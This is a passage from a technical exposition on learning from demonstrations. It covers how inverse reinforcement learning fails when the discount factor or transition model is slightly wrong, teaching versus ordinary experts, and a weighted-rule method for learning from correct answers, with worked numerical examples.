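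The Boltzmann model tolerates many more errors if the learner only needs the optimal policies. For example, a driver might use the worst route more often than the second-best one out of habit. The learner will still choose the best route as long as the driver uses it most often.

None of these models tolerates an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that even a small error can have a large effect. In 2022, they had expected the effect to be small.

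In the river example, the driver has a discount factor of 0.9, but suppose the learner assumes 0.89. Under the learner's model, the driver's behavior fits a reward that subtracts 0.89M when the driver will be on the south bank next hour and adds M an hour later, for any M, because the two terms cancel. At the true discount factor, the later M is worth 0.9M now, so each hour that ends on the south bank brings a net gain of 0.01M. If M is 10, the gain is a negligible 0.1. If M is 1,000, the gain is 10, and a robot that maximizes this reward with the correct discount factor will move to the south bank and stay there. If M is −1,000, it will do the same on the north bank.

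Wrong transition probabilities can do similar damage, because a large reward for success and a large penalty for failure may cancel out at the assumed success rate but not at the true one.

The 2024 paper measures the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite order. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. If every reward function is a candidate, any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a difference below 0.5.

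Skalse and Abate also show that a learner using the Boltzmann or causal-entropy model is guaranteed to infer a reward within ε of the true one if and only if the expert behaves exactly as the model predicts for some reward within ε of the true one. A driver who acts as if tolls were slightly higher than they are would usually meet this condition.

Even a very accurate model of the expert's behavior may not be enough to infer the reward. Suppose one driver prefers the northern of two routes by 0.001 and another prefers the southern one by the same amount. The first takes the northern route 50.025% of the time and the second takes it 49.975%. Their rewards are opposites, at a distance of 1, but a tiny error in the observed policy would lead to inferring one instead of the other. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behavior changes continuously with the reward has this weakness.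 In this example the mistake would make almost no difference to the driver, but the distance doesn't reflect that because it compares only rankings.

All of these are worst-case results. In the river example, the learner makes a serious mistake only if it chooses a reward with a very large M. Restricting the possible rewards can prevent this, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward. For instance, if the learner knows that only one particular transition earns any reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best, so getting it wrong does no harm.

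### When small errors stay small

Hong and colleagues measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's actual choice probabilities and the assumed ones. They first show that when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, for any set of demonstrations there is an expert who differs arbitrarily little from the learner's model but whose reward is far from the one the learner infers. For that expert, the squared error in the reward's parameters is more than half of the largest possible.

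Suppose one demonstration contains a steering angle of 12.37 degrees. The proof constructs an expert whose probability distribution, under the true reward, has a sharp peak at exactly that angle. The peak is so narrow that it barely affects the divergence, but the learner's model doesn't include it, so the learner explains the angle with a different reward. Hong and colleagues consider such experts unlikely in practice.

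They then give a condition that rules out such cases. The logarithm of each action's probability must be strongly concave in the reward's parameters, meaning it curves downward at a rate of at least some c > 0 everywhere. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate must never make them switch to vanilla. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most 2/c times the average divergence over the states the expert visits, so halving that divergence halves the bound.

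The bound can still be loose. For a choice between two routes, with the difference in reward as the only parameter, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of taking one route. If the possible rewards keep p between 20% and 80%, c is 0.16 and the bound is 12.5 times the divergence. If p can be anywhere between 1% and 99%, it is about 200 times the divergence. If the reward has no effect on the choice at some junction, the condition fails.

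Hong and colleagues tested simulated biases in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. When the condition was likely to hold, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward. They found the same with a bias derived from real human demonstrations.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues don't establish when the condition should hold, and that they assume only one reward fits the data best. In the river example, this assumption would fix M, whose freedom to vary made a small error so harmful. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring the distance between parameters. Doubling every reward can move the parameters a long way without changing any decision. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together but lead to opposite actions.

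A learner can also be wrong about which options the expert considered. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 study by Freedman and colleagues, which found that this mistake can sometimes be catastrophic. It directly affects methods that treat a missing trip as evidence. If a driver has never heard of a shortcut, never taking it is no evidence that it is forbidden.

### Experts who teach

An expert who knows someone is watching may choose demonstrations for what they reveal. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) found in two experiments that people behave differently when teaching a task than when just doing it, in ways that a Bayesian model of teaching predicts. Standard inverse reinforcement learning also learned more from the teaching demonstrations. These demonstrations are not a random sample of the expert's everyday behavior, and a learner that expects teaching can draw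 much stronger conclusions from them.

But the learner may not know whether the expert is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that assuming ordinary behavior is the safer choice when the person and the learner want the same outcome. A learner designed for ordinary behavior does at least as well with a teacher who chooses demonstrations to suit it as with an ordinary expert. With an ordinary expert, a learner designed for teachers does no better than one designed for ordinary behavior, and it may do much worse.

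For example, suppose a bridge is open with probability 75%, and a learner sees one trip and guesses whether the bridge is open. When it is open, an ordinary driver takes it half the time and a tunnel the other half, while a teacher always takes the bridge. When it is closed, both take the tunnel. The table shows how often each learner guesses correctly.

| | Driver is teaching | Driver is not teaching |
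|---|---|---|
| Learner expects teaching | 100% | 62.5% |
| Learner expects ordinary behavior | 75% | 75% |

After a tunnel trip, the learner that assumes ordinary behavior still assigns a higher probability to the bridge being open, so it always guesses "open". The learner that assumes teaching infers that the bridge must be closed. Milli and Dragan's experiments with human data also showed that the assumption of teaching is fragile.

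### Assuming only that the answers are correct

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes nothing about how the expert chooses among correct answers. The learner sees questions, each with one correct answer from the expert, and later has to answer new ones. A question may have an enormous number of correct answers, since the solution to a mathematics problem, for example, can be worded in many ways. The learner knows a finite list of possible rules for what counts as correct, which includes the true rule. The same approach covers tasks with several steps if actions have deterministic outcomes, because the learner can treat a whole sequence of actions as one answer.

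Maximum likelihood works well if the learner instead has a short list of possible experts, as Horning's learner had a list of grammars ranked by prior probability. But even one rule allows many experts. With ten questions and three correct answers to each, there are 7¹⁰ (about 280 million) ways just to choose which correct answers an expert ever uses.

Joshi and colleagues show what goes wrong if the learner allows all of these experts. Suppose every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. Under one rule only 0 is correct, and under the other both are. The first rule is true, so the expert always answers 0. Maximum likelihood makes the learner answer 0 to every question it has seen, but allows it to answer 1 to all the others, because the broader rule also fits the data. With 1,000 demonstrations and 100,000 equally likely questions, a learner that overgeneralizes in this way may be right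 only 1% of the time.

The usual remedy is to assume that the expert chooses uniformly among the correct answers. Each answer of 0 then has probability 1 under the narrow rule and 1/2 under the broad one, so the learner soon prefers the narrow rule. But this assumption can also be badly wrong, as Joshi and colleagues show with a single question and two rules:

- Rule A accepts a standard answer and 99 others.
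- Rule B accepts the same standard answer and 100 others, none of which rule A accepts.

Rule B is true, and the expert always gives the standard answer. That answer has probability 1/100 under rule A and 1/101 under rule B, so each demonstration multiplies the odds in favor of rule A by 1.01. After 1,000 demonstrations, those odds are about 21,000 to 1. The learner then chooses uniformly among rule A's answers and is right 1% of the time, although copying the expert would have made it right every time.

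The least-mass rule for positive examples relies on the same kind of reasoning. It works when the examples are spread over the target set in a known way. An expert who favors one answer violates that assumption, and more data from that expert makes the learner more confident in its mistake.

### A learner that hedges between rules

A natural alternative is to discard every rule that rejects a demonstrated answer, then give the answer that the most remaining rules accept. This handles both examples above, but it can learn very slowly. Suppose there are a million rules and each question has two possible answers, A and B. The expert always answers A, and the true rule accepts only A. On each question, a different wrong rule accepts only B, and all the other wrong rules accept both. The vote is tied every time. If the learner breaks every tie in favor of B, it discards only one wrong rule per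 mistake and makes 999,999 mistakes.

Joshi and colleagues solve this by giving each rule a weight, which starts at 1:

1. Give the answer whose accepting rules have the largest total weight.
2. Look at the expert's answer, and set the weight of every rule that rejects it to zero.
3. Double the weight of every rule that accepts the expert's answer but rejects the learner's.
4. Leave the other weights unchanged.

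The learner never finds out whether its own answer was correct. In the example with a million rules, it makes one mistake. The true rule then has a weight of 2, and no single other rule can tie with it again.

This works in general because each mistake doubles the true rule's weight, while the total weight never rises above N, the original number of rules. The weight added in step 3 belongs to rules that accept only the expert's answer, and step 2 removes all the weight of rules that accept only the learner's. The learner's answer had the largest total, so at least as much weight is removed as is added. The true rule never loses its weight, so after M mistakes its weight is 2ᴹ. This can't exceed N, so M is at most log₂ N. With a million rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however long the sequence of questions.

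This guarantee doesn't depend on any distribution. To bound the error on new questions, Joshi and colleagues assume that the questions are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The learner goes through the demonstrations once and keeps every version of its weights. For each new question, it picks one of these versions at random. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate after m demonstrations is at most

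(16 log N + 12 log(2/δ)) / m.

With a million rules, about 7,700 demonstrations are enough to be 95% sure of an error rate below 5%. The expert can base each answer on everything that came before, as Gold's presenter did, provided the answer is correct.

If the expert sometimes makes mistakes, the learner can't discard a rule after one contradiction. Another version of the method changes the weights by smaller amounts, and the learner aims to do nearly as well as the expert. The number of demonstrations needed then grows in proportion to 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, where ε is the allowed gap between the learner's and the expert's performance. Joshi and colleagues note that a 2007 method by Syed and Schapire would give a similar guarantee, but without the faster rate for experts who are always correct.

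The main practical obstacle is computation. A straightforward program has to store a weight for every rule, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of adjustable parameters. Joshi and colleagues have in mind training language models on expert answers, which would involve far too many rules to list.

### What counts as success

This learner succeeds by giving one correct answer to each question. It doesn't have to find the true rule, list all the correct answers or imitate the expert. In the example where the expert always answers 0, the learner answers 0 forever and never finds out whether 1 would also have been acceptable, so by Gold's standard it has not identified the true rule.

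Suppose there is only one possible rule, and it accepts every answer. The learner then achieves the easier goal without any demonstrations, but Joshi and colleagues prove that it can't learn to imitate the expert, however many demonstrations it sees. If there are twice as many equally likely questions as demonstrations, at least half the questions don't appear in the demonstrations, and the expert could choose either of two correct answers to each of them.

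Success is easier still if the learner can give several answers and only one has to be correct. Allowing several answers makes sense when checking an answer is much easier than finding one, as with a computer program that someone can test. With N possible rules, k answers per question and an expert who is always correct, a modified version of the method makes at most log N / log(k + 1) mistakes. For a million rules and nine answers, that is at most six mistakes.

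Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, found that letting the learner give a second answer helps even more when the expert is unreliable. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and the expert gives the correct one 52% of the time. A learner that can give only one answer has to work out which one the expert gives more often, and it needs about 1,700 demonstrations to be 95% sure. If the expert were right 50.2% of the time, it would need about 170,000. A learner that can give two answers gives both, which always includes the correct one.

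They prove that this advantage is general. With two or more answers, the number of demonstrations needed to come within ε of the expert's success rate grows in proportion to 1/ε, however bad the expert is, whereas with one answer it can grow in proportion to 1/ε². For a million rules, a gap of 5% and 95% confidence, fewer than 1,500 demonstrations are enough with two answers, while Joshi and colleagues' guarantee for one answer requires more than a million.

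If the learner may give k answers instead of two, it needs even fewer examples, because the term that depends on the number of rules is divided by log k. This further reduction can disappear if the learner has to do well under every rule on the list at once, but the improvement from 1/ε² to 1/ε remains. In the example with the unreliable expert, the learner that gives both answers does not know which is correct, so whoever uses them must be able to tell.
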